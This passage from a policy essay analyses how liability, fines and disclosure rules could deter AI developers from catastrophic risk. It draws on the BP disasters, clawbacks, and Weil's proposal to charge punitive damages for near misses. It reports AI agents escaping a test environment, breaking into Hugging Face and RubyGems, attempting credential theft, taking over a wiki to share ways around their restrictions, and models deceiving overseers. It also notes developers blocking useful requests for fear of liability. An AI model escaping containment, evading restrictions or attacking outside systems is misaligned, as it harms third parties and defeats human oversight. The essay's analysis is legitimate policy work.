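Companies may also be fatalistic about very large losses. Ball, who proposed the private certification scheme described earlier, argued in a discussion on Hyperdimensional that companies tend to ignore liabilities big enough to ruin them. Ball compared this to the chipmaker TSMC's attitude to an invasion of Taiwan, which would be so disastrous that the company sees little point in planning for it. Ball mentioned evidence from other industries but did not name any, and excluded the largest technology companies from the argument. Fatalism would be a mistake for a company that could pay, because the precaution would still save its shareholders money.

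### The race for market share

Competition draws safety spending towards frequent, visible faults and away from rare catastrophes. Trout distinguishes between accidents that hurt a developer's customers and accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a developer that solved this problem would win business. A developer that stopped its test models from releasing computer worms would gain much less, because customers can't easily see the improvement and most of the victims would be outsiders.

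Trout adds that safety research often has a high fixed cost, which a company has to pay however much it sells. When more competitors share the market, each sells less and has more trouble recovering that cost.

Fear of losing to competitors can reduce care further. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because its business loses money or because an accident bankrupts it. If business failure is the bigger threat, the company spends even less on care than it would because of its limited assets alone, since each dollar spent on care makes that failure more likely. If accidents are the bigger threat, it may spend too much. Trout thinks the most pressing threat for many AI start-ups is falling behind competitors.

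Delay matters as much as the direct expense of a precaution. Suppose the $300 million precaution also postpones a release by a month, and $400 million of profit goes to a competitor with a similar model. The precaution now costs the developer $700 million and saves it $500 million in expected damages, so the developer won't take it. Society would still gain from the precaution, because the $400 million only moves from one company to another. A penalty equal to the harm is therefore too small, and would have to exceed $140 billion to make the developer accept the delay. A rule that delayed both companies equally would remove most of the problem.

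Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive but not strong. It includes press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on how to control superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 per cent said safety research should get more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included common problems such as bias, about as many wanted more priority for it, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers from this difference that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, but the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

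In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Kolt also blames competitive pressure, and notes that only about 2 per cent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. That figure is several years old, and conference papers are a poor measure of what companies do internally.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. According to Trout, a 1986 study by Farber and Martin found that companies in industries with fewer competitors invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. The effect of financial pressure is better supported. Companies in financial trouble tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries.

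Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A month later, it still postponed training its next model while asking for mandatory checks on the industry, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* Dario Amodei said the delay would last six weeks or more and that no incident had prompted it.

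So competitive pressure doesn't always decide what a company does. But the delay is weak evidence of how companies would respond to penalties, because Anthropic was not responding to a fine. The delay is also short, and Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic wanted most measures meant to slow AI development to apply to the whole industry.

### Leaders who doubt the danger or accept it

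If the developer's leaders believe the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the $300 million precaution would seem worthwhile to them only if the penalty exceeded $600 billion, which few developers could pay.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will release a dangerous model in the mistaken belief that it is safe. Trout applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to this problem, which arises even if everyone means well. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous type of model to be safe, and their mistakes are independent. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will release it. A penalty does little to deter that developer, because it doesn't expect to pay.

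Other leaders believe in the danger and carry on. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley Escalates Warnings About Existential Risks of AI*, notes that leading industry figures have warned of an existential threat for years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Some staff agree. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the odds of extinction above 10 per cent.

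People who accept a 10 per cent chance of dying from AI could still respond to a fine. These estimates are about AI in general, not about one company's next model. Someone who expects competitors to build dangerous AI anyway may think that stopping would barely improve their own chance of survival. But their company would pay the fine only if its own model caused the disaster, so stopping would avoid the fine.

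The problem is harder if leaders think that the winner of the race will shape humanity's future. Trout argues that key decision-makers in the industry appear to believe this. Such a leader may consider even $100 billion a small price for making sure that the right company wins.

### Fines for routine violations

The studies of Indian and American factories described earlier suggest that companies respond to legal penalties for routine pollution, but those studies are a poor guide to catastrophes. A plant manager who breaks a pollution limit every month soon learns how often the regulator notices and how large the fines are. The manager will probably still be in the job when the fine arrives, and can see within weeks whether a new filter has solved the problem. A developer gets none of this feedback about a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year.

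Routine penalties can even lead managers to focus on the wrong risks. A manager with a limited safety budget will spend it on preventing the small violations that are fined often, and those measures may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### BP after Texas City

BP had two disasters in the United States five years apart, and was penalized in between. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, fined BP a then-record $21.3 million that year. In 2007, BP agreed to plead guilty to an environmental crime and pay another $50 million. BP's profit in 2005 was about $22 billion, so the two fines together came to little more than one day's profit. Lawsuits cost much more, and BP set aside about $2 billion for victims' claims.

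In October 2009, OSHA proposed a further $87 million in fines, mostly because it found that BP had not corrected hazards at the refinery as agreed. BP disputed this and later settled part of the case for $50.6 million. On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil leaked for 87 days. By 2018, BP put the total cost at about $65 billion.

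Penalties and damages of roughly $2 billion did not prevent another disaster at BP. OSHA's 2009 findings may be better evidence of how BP responded than the blowout is, because they concern the same refinery and the same kinds of hazard.

But we can't tell whether BP would have been even less careful without the earlier penalties. Deepwater drilling is a different business from refining, with different managers and regulators. Contractors also did much of the work on the rig, and even careful companies can have accidents.

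The sequence also did not test a very large penalty. Before the spill, BP's managers had no example of a company paying $65 billion for an accident. Federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for economic damage at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP waived the cap after the spill. Expecting a government rescue is a less likely explanation for any carelessness, since Trout's brief review suggests that BP received little such help.

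BP has not had a comparable disaster since 2010, but one company's record over 16 years is too little evidence to tell whether the $65 billion reduced its risk. If its yearly chance of a disaster had stayed at 2 per cent, it would still have had a 72 per cent chance of going 16 years without one. If the penalty had halved the risk, that chance would have been 85 per cent.

BP's history is more informative about what managers measured. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker investigated the company's refineries after Texas City and reported in 2007 that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. Injury rates mostly reflect frequent accidents such as falls, which have little to do with explosions.

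The same confusion appeared on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting on the day of the blowout, partly to mark seven years without an injury that had kept anyone off work. Transocean later described 2010 as its best year for safety and paid its executives bonuses partly based on this. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it rewarded managers for reducing harmful chatbot answers and took the improvement as evidence that its containment was secure.

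### What developers tell investors

Investors could put pressure on managers if they knew how much a catastrophe might cost. US securities law requires companies to disclose their main risks before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026, and the warnings in it are unusually long and severe. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that they take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for xAI's owner, SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts almost 70,000 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against fewer than 16,000 in Meta's.

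Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models' abilities might grow faster than its safety measures, and the models had become better at getting around some of those measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

The warnings about liability are more relevant to a fine. A severe incident could expose Anthropic to legal claims, and the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover the harm. Anthropic reportedly doubts whether its current policies would provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Some of its contracts also commit it to covering other parties' losses without limit, according to Sellers (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits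 a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

These disclosures are strong evidence that Anthropic's managers know about the risk, but much weaker evidence that it has changed their decisions. Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, while an extra warning does the company almost no harm. A statement that losses may exceed insurance is also difficult to reflect in a share price, because it includes no estimate of how likely those losses are.

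Mills calls the warnings the most extreme in the history of such filings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger considerably. Both could be right, because the language is extraordinary for a share offering but mild for a company whose chief executive sees at least a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity.

Analysts may find moderate accidents easier to deal with. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, one analyst treats rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as AI agents gain autonomy, and that could lead to legal liability and tighter regulation. Investors who see the risk this way might well press for precautions against a $5 billion accident.

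Disclosure could still strengthen a penalty indirectly. If a model caused the kind of disaster its developer had described to investors, the developer would struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Making executives pay

The main response to short tenure is to penalize the people who make the decisions personally. A company can defer part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it after a disaster. It can also take back money it has already paid (a clawback). Regulators can require the company to name the executive responsible for each major risk, so that nobody can later claim it was someone else's job.

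In the earlier example, the manager gave up $1.5 million in bonuses by taking the precaution. The table shows how much the manager would need to have at stake to make that worthwhile, assuming successors keep the precaution in place.

| How long the manager's pay stays at risk | Reduction in the chance of disaster over that time | Amount the manager must have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, until the manager leaves | 2.4 percentage points | $62 million |
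| 10 years | 4.7 percentage points | $32 million |
| 15 years | 6.8 percentage points | $22 million |

Deferral therefore makes a moderate personal penalty much more effective. It also gives managers a reason to care whether their successors maintain the precautions.

Existing clawback rules would rarely apply to an AI disaster. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover bonuses that executives received because of errors in the accounts, even if the executives were not at fault. The companies are not allowed to reimburse them. An escaped worm would not trigger the rule unless it also led the company to correct its accounts.

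Companies can use clawbacks more broadly if their contracts allow it. In 2017, the board of Wells Fargo took back $75 million from two former executives after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. This doesn't show that the threat of clawbacks prevents misconduct, and opening fake accounts was an everyday practice at the bank rather than a rare catastrophe.

The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 is a warning against relying on financial incentives alone. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost shares once worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the prospect of that loss had not made the bank safe. He had also received hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous years. Deferring his pay for longer would have put more of that money at risk, though it might not have changed his view of the danger.

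Since 2016, Britain has required banks to name the senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can fine or ban those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. It is hard to judge how much this has reduced the risk of a crisis, because banks also had to hold more capital over the same period.

Criminal cases show why it helps to name someone as responsible in advance. Fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a blast at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, later went to prison for a year for conspiring to break mine safety rules. After Deepwater Horizon, prosecutors charged two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and nobody went to prison. The supervisors had made decisions on the day, but had not set BP's budgets or safety targets.

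Losing a job can also be a serious threat. Trout describes how the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. The body could act before a disaster, whereas penalties for harm apply only afterwards.

In the discussion on Hyperdimensional, a reader who works in mortgage finance said that many people who behaved badly before the 2008 crisis soon returned to the industry. The reader therefore suggested bans or prison where financial ruin isn't enough. A ban might be especially effective against AI founders, who may care more about building the technology than about another billion dollars.

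Insurance can weaken the effect of personal penalties. Companies commonly insure their directors against legal costs and damages, and Sellers reports that this insurance is becoming more expensive for Anthropic. Lawmakers who want executives to bear some of the cost of a disaster will have to stop companies and insurers from paying that share for them.

Personal accountability is much less effective against optimism. An executive who put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent would need to have about $200 million at stake for 15 years before the precaution looked worthwhile, compared with $22 million for one who believed the true figure.

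## Would heavy penalties make companies hide or avoid finding dangers?

Heavy penalties can make a company hide dangers or avoid looking for them, because its own investigations produce evidence that can be used against it. The effect is strongest for incidents that outsiders would struggle to trace to the company, and weak for disasters that investigators would trace to it anyway. Lawmakers can counter it by setting much lower penalties for companies that look for problems and report them, while still making them pay for the harm.

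### The monitoring problem

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, describes how heavier fines can discourage companies from monitoring their employees for crimes. Monitoring deters some crimes, which lowers a company's expected fines, but it also exposes crimes that the authorities would have missed, which raises them. If the second effect is larger, a heavier fine makes monitoring less attractive.

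The same logic applies to AI agents that break into other companies' systems. Suppose a developer's agents cause 10 minor break-ins a year, each costing the developer $500,000 in disruption, and outsiders trace one of them. A monitoring system that costs $1 million a year would prevent four of the break-ins, and its logs would let investigators trace half of the remaining six. Break-ins would fall from 10 to six a year, but fines would rise from one to three.

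| Fine per break-in | Yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly cost with monitoring | Does the developer monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| $100,000 | $5.1 million | $4.3 million | Yes |
| $1 million | $6 million | $7 million | No |

The $1 million fine therefore causes four extra break-ins a year.

Let *n*₀ and *n*₁ be the number of incidents without and with monitoring, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the chance that each one leads to a fine. A heavier fine discourages monitoring if

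*n*₁*q*₁ > *n*₀*q*₀

which holds here because 3 is greater than 1. If monitoring prevented all but one of the break-ins, the left side would be only 0.5, and a heavier fine would encourage monitoring.

The effect of a heavy fine also depends on the kind of safety measure a company is considering. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) separate measures that make wrongdoing harder from those that make it easier to detect. For an AI developer, a heavier fine encourages better containment, which makes break-ins harder without creating evidence. But it can discourage keeping detailed logs of what agents did, because those logs can be used as evidence against the company.

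### Lower penalties for companies that report

Arlen and Kraakman propose setting a very high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still owe the harm divided by the chance of detection, as under the multiplier principle.

If each break-in does $1 million of harm to outsiders, and a monitored break-in has a 1 in 2 chance of coming to light, the reduced fine is $2 million. The developer would expect to pay three of these fines a year, or $6 million, which equals the harm from its six break-ins.

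The developer could still hide the break-ins that its monitors find. If a hidden break-in has a 1 in 5 chance of coming to light, the fine for hiding it has to exceed $10 million, or hiding it will be cheaper than paying $2 million for certain. Fining companies that don't monitor the same amount would also make monitoring worthwhile. The developer would expect to lose more than $15 million a year without monitoring, including from disruption to itself, compared with $10 million if it monitors and reports.

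A safe harbour could also persuade the developer to monitor. If a certificate for the monitoring system brought full immunity, the developer would spend $4 million a year and owe nothing for the $6 million of harm. But full immunity would leave it with too little reason to do less of the risky activity.

Arlen and Kraakman's penalty reductions also depend on specific acts, many of which an outsider can check. A regulator can see when a report arrived and whether the developer handed over its logs, whereas a certifier has to judge whether the developer is safe, which is difficult.

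A large gap between the penalties for hidden and reported incidents also makes a company's promise to investigate every incident more believable. Employees won't take that promise seriously if they expect the company to change its mind when an investigation would be embarrassing. If the penalty for a hidden incident is five times the penalty for a reported one, the company has an obvious reason to keep its word.

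Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees. They think the basic structure also suits accidents for which a company is strictly liable, although the best penalty size may differ.

### Compliance programmes for show

The US Sentencing Guidelines reward reporting more than they reward compliance programmes, which earn the 60 per cent discount described earlier. A company's fine typically falls by 90 to 95 per cent if it promptly reports its own offence before the government is close to discovering it, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility.

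Arlen and Kraakman still judged in 1997 that the Guidelines did not give companies proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report. They also noted that some federal prosecutors went further than the Guidelines and declined to charge companies that had good programmes. Declining to charge is much closer to a safe harbour, because the company avoids the fine completely.

Critics object that these rewards encourage companies to buy compliance programmes for show. A court can easily see that a company has a manual, a training course and a compliance officer, but it can't easily tell whether they prevent misconduct. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that companies can use compliance spending like insurance. Once a company has spent enough to shift the blame to its employees, its leaders may become less careful.

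The next table adds a sham programme to the example. It costs $200,000 a year and detects nothing, but a court accepts it as genuine. The full fine is $10 million per break-in, reduced by 60 per cent for a company with a programme and by 90 per cent for one that also reports what its programme finds.

| Developer's choice | Break-ins | Own losses and programme costs | Expected fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
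| No programme | 10 | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Sham programme | 10 | $5.2 million | $4 million | $9.2 million |
| Real programme without reporting | 6 | $4 million | $12 million | $16 million |
| Real programme with reporting | 6 | $4 million | $3 million | $7 million |

With only the 60 per cent discount available, the sham is the cheapest choice and the real programme is the most expensive. The larger discount for reporting makes the real programme the cheapest, because a sham detects nothing and so cannot earn that discount. But the developer then pays only $3 million for $6 million of harm. Lawmakers would have to double the full fine to $20 million to correct this, and the real programme with reporting would still be the cheapest choice.

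A developer could also report trivial incidents to build up credit and hide the serious ones. The discount should therefore apply only to the incident the developer reported.

The Guidelines apply only to companies convicted of a crime. Many AI accidents would not be crimes by the developer, so lawmakers would have to write similar reductions into AI laws.

### Testing an AI model

A frontier developer's own tests are often the best source of information about a model's dangers, but they could also become the strongest evidence against the developer in court. If a model released a worm, victims could use an old test report to show that the developer knew this might happen. A court might then find that releasing the model was reckless, which can lead to punitive damages and would remove the developer's immunity under a bill like Illinois's SB 3444. A developer that never ran the test could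 say it didn't know about the danger. Victims could reply that a careful developer would have tested, but they would have to prove what the test would have found.

A large penalty should usually encourage testing when investigators could easily trace a disaster to the developer. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a new model has a flaw, and the flaw would bring a 5 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster in the first year. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $500 million in damages. A $50 million test would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $1 billion. Because the fix would be needed only one time in 10, testing and fixing would cost $150 million on average. A strictly liable developer that can pay for the disaster will therefore run the test. The test report would not make it liable, because strict liability does not depend on what the developer knew. Lawmakers would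 still have to limit punitive damages based on the report.

With secret misuse, however, heavy penalties could discourage a developer from looking for danger. Suppose there is a 1 per cent yearly chance that terrorists use a model to carry out a $100 billion attack. If the developer kept records of users' conversations, it could catch some of the plotters and halve that chance. But the records would also raise the chance of linking an attack to the model from 20 to 90 per cent. The developer's expected damages would rise from $200 million to $450 million a year, so a developer that cared only about damages would not keep the records, and a larger penalty would make it even less willing to. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because the records would still make the developer easier to identify.

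### What OpenAI did not report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. It also notified the European Commission's AI Office.

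OpenAI was less open about two earlier incidents. In one, agents given harmless web-search tasks took over a German-language wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI knew about this for weeks but kept it secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

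The other incident, in May, involved RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. In September, three independent researchers traced it to OpenAI's agents. The agents had uploaded more than 2,000 packages in two days, and RubyGems had to stop new users from signing up for about four days (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had been carrying out benign tasks.

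The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) states that the agents tried to steal credentials, but this is less certain. The researchers found attempts to steal keys that programs use to log in, although Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, notes that nobody knows whether the attempts succeeded. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI did not report the wiki incident to the AI Office either.

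OpenAI may not have broken the law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes two gaps in the duty to report a "serious incident":

- The Act's definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding.
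- The Act generally applies to models on the EU market. An incident that involves only an internal model may therefore fall outside it. The Hugging Face breach was easier to bring within the Act because one of the models involved had already been released to the public.

These incidents are weak evidence that heavy fines cause concealment. All three happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission was first able to fine developers under these rules. OpenAI also reported what seems to have been the most serious of them. Developers have other reasons to keep quiet, such as their reputation and, in OpenAI's case, a planned share sale. A heavy penalty would add to those reasons, but these cases don't show by how much.

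OpenAI had apparently not told RubyGems about the attack. Willison suggests that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or found it and decided to say nothing. These problems would need different remedies.

### Making silence more expensive

A separate fine for concealment would give a developer that knows about an incident a reason to report it. The fine has to be large because the concealment may never be discovered. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report a serious incident. If the chance of discovery were 1 in 5, the expected fine would be at most $200,000, far less than many incidents would cost the developer in lawsuits and lost customers.

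But a fine for concealment can make the monitoring problem worse, since a developer that never detects an incident has nothing to conceal. In its recommendations for California's SB 53, LawAI therefore proposes also requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It points out a similar weakness in the existing law, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can limit what the state learns by assessing that risk less thoroughly.

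LawAI would also define reportable incidents by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. The state could demand records and testimony, and developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. In the terrorism example, requiring developers to keep certain records would remove the incentive to operate without them, but it would also reduce users' privacy.

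OpenAI has promised to disclose more. In September 2026 it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it if disclosure does the company too much harm. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that disclosure of rogue AI activity must be mandatory because OpenAI had already shown poor judgement about what to reveal.

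Whistleblowers make concealment riskier. If protecting them raised the chance that a hidden break-in comes to light from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2, the fine for hiding it would need to exceed $4 million rather than $10 million. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that the law also deters partly by expressing social condemnation, and that this too requires governments to detect wrongdoing reliably.

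A recent case shows how hard it can be to protect the right people. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an allegation that they had shared it with an outside safety organisation. The researchers dispute the company's account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

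SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can act on them. It does not list private evaluators among the recipients. Protecting employees who report to accredited evaluators would help, but companies would reasonably want limits on what employees could share, since model weights and security details can be dangerous.

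Lawmakers could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. If AI regulators did the same, a heavier fine would increase employees' incentive to reveal an incident as well as the company's incentive to hide it.

A third approach is to limit the use of safety reports in court. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is already not an admission of wrongdoing, but victims can still use what they learn. LawAI suggests that regulators could also protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as in aviation. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had passed laws giving companies' environmental audits some form of privilege. Arlen and Kraakman thought these laws were flawed too.

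If safety reports and their contents cannot be used in court, a company could put its most damaging evidence in a report to keep it from victims. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but let victims obtain the logs and test results behind it. Victims could still find it harder to prove carelessness, though this matters much less under strict liability than under negligence. A lawmaker who wants both honest reports and full compensation should therefore consider combining protected reports with strict liability.

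### Excessive caution and withdrawal

Large penalties can also make companies withdraw products that do more good than harm. The best-known example is the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in the United States. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the vaccine's makers faced nine product liability suits in total between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

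Many of the suits alleged brain damage that later research did not link to the vaccine. The manufacturers were therefore responding partly to the risk of mistaken verdicts, and accurately applied penalties would have done less harm. The vaccine also protected people who never bought it, so the manufacturers received only part of its value.

AI developers could react in the same way by refusing useful requests. A model that answers a biologist's question about a virus may speed up the search for a treatment, but the developer earns very little from the answer and could owe billions if a terrorist used a similar one, so it may block the whole subject. Blocking it would be right if the answers added enough to the risk of an attack, but the developer has little reason to check, because the patients who would have benefited can't sue.

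Withdrawing a product may not remove the danger. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that the RubyGems agents appear to have been part of a training run. A developer that cancels a release can also keep using the model internally, where it can still cause this kind of incident. A penalty should therefore cover training and internal use as well as released products.

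Finally, a penalty can drive careful companies out of a market and leave it to companies with less to lose. As explained earlier, strict liability would lead a developer with $100 billion to close the AI service that earned $700 million a year. But a competitor with $10 billion could take over the customers, skip the $300 million precaution and expect to pay $100 million a year in damages. It would keep $600 million a year, and the yearly chance of disaster would be 1 per cent, twice as high as if the richer developer had run the service with the precaution.

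This problem is more serious for risky uses of AI than for training frontier models, because even a small company can run agents on a model whose weights are free to download.

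## Can penalties be designed so that catastrophes count before they happen?

Penalties can make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, but only if someone other than the developer can judge that risk. Courts could charge for the danger that smaller accidents reveal. Insurers could charge for the risk every year, rival developers could share the cost of a catastrophe, and a safe harbour could stop protecting a developer once the harm is very large. Only the courts' charge after smaller accidents could reflect losses larger than the whole industry could pay.

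### Charging for near misses

A developer with $40 billion could pay at most 0.4 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, so an ordinary penalty gives it little reason to prevent such a loss. Weil proposes collecting damages earlier, after near misses. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would compensate the victims and pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

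Suppose running a model for a year carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer can expect two near misses that year, the court should add $500 million to the damages for each. The developer then expects to pay the full $1 billion, even though the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen that year.

Under ordinary liability, a precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe saves the developer $2 million a year, because the developer has only $40 billion to lose. With punitive damages for near misses, the same precaution saves it $500 million a year, which is the whole reduction in expected harm.

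Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for what each victim should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *S* is the victim's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
- *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct is expected to cause.
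- *E*ₚ measures how far the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes steps to prevent this kind of injury. If steps that halve the injury also halve the risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

The last two terms assign more of the punitive damages to the incidents most closely related to a catastrophe. Suppose a model causes equal losses by deceiving its overseers, which has a value of 1, and by giving a customer bad tax advice, which has a value of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the punitive damages are $833 million for the deception and $167 million for the tax advice.

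Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

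Punitive damages of this kind would cover only the risk of losses too large for ordinary damages. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil suggests basing the threshold on the developer's insurance. Liability policies tended to stop at about $10 billion, which would pay for roughly 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. Courts could start from a low threshold and let a developer raise it by showing that it had more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of losses above $100 billion.

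### Could courts put a number on the risk?

The hardest term to estimate is *N*. Weil suggests expert evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate how likely it is to be capable of each one and how likely it would be to use that ability. The total expected harm is a minimum, because the evaluators will miss some possibilities. The court should use the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or released the model, not one inflated by hindsight.

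Weil argues that juries don't need to be accurate in every case, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. But estimates of tiny probabilities can easily be off by a factor of ten, and errors that are as likely to be too low as too high can still raise the average charge. If juries are equally likely to put a 1 in 10,000 risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the charge for a near miss will be either $5 billion or $50 million. The average is about $2.5 billion, five times the correct charge of $500 million.

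A fixed formula in a statute would narrow the range. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that checks an incident against a list of dangerous features and raises punitive damages for each feature present. Weil considers that formula arbitrary, partly because many of the features are matters of degree. Weil would welcome a simple formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate, but nobody has produced one yet.

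American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and Weil's clinical trial example would require 200 times. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, which would exclude nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe. In one encouraging precedent, from 1993, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm.

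Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes on their own. A state legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement for AI cases and warn developers in advance, which might answer some constitutional objections. A fine for near misses would avoid the special limits on punitive damages, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

### Rare warnings and suppressed warnings

Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if developers expect few near misses. How few is too few depends on the developer's wealth. For one near miss, a court can collect no more than the developer's assets, *y*. A developer that expects *n* near misses a year therefore expects to pay at most about *n* × *y*, while the expected harm is *p* × *L*, the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss. The charge can cover the harm only if

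*n* / *p* ≥ *L* / *y*

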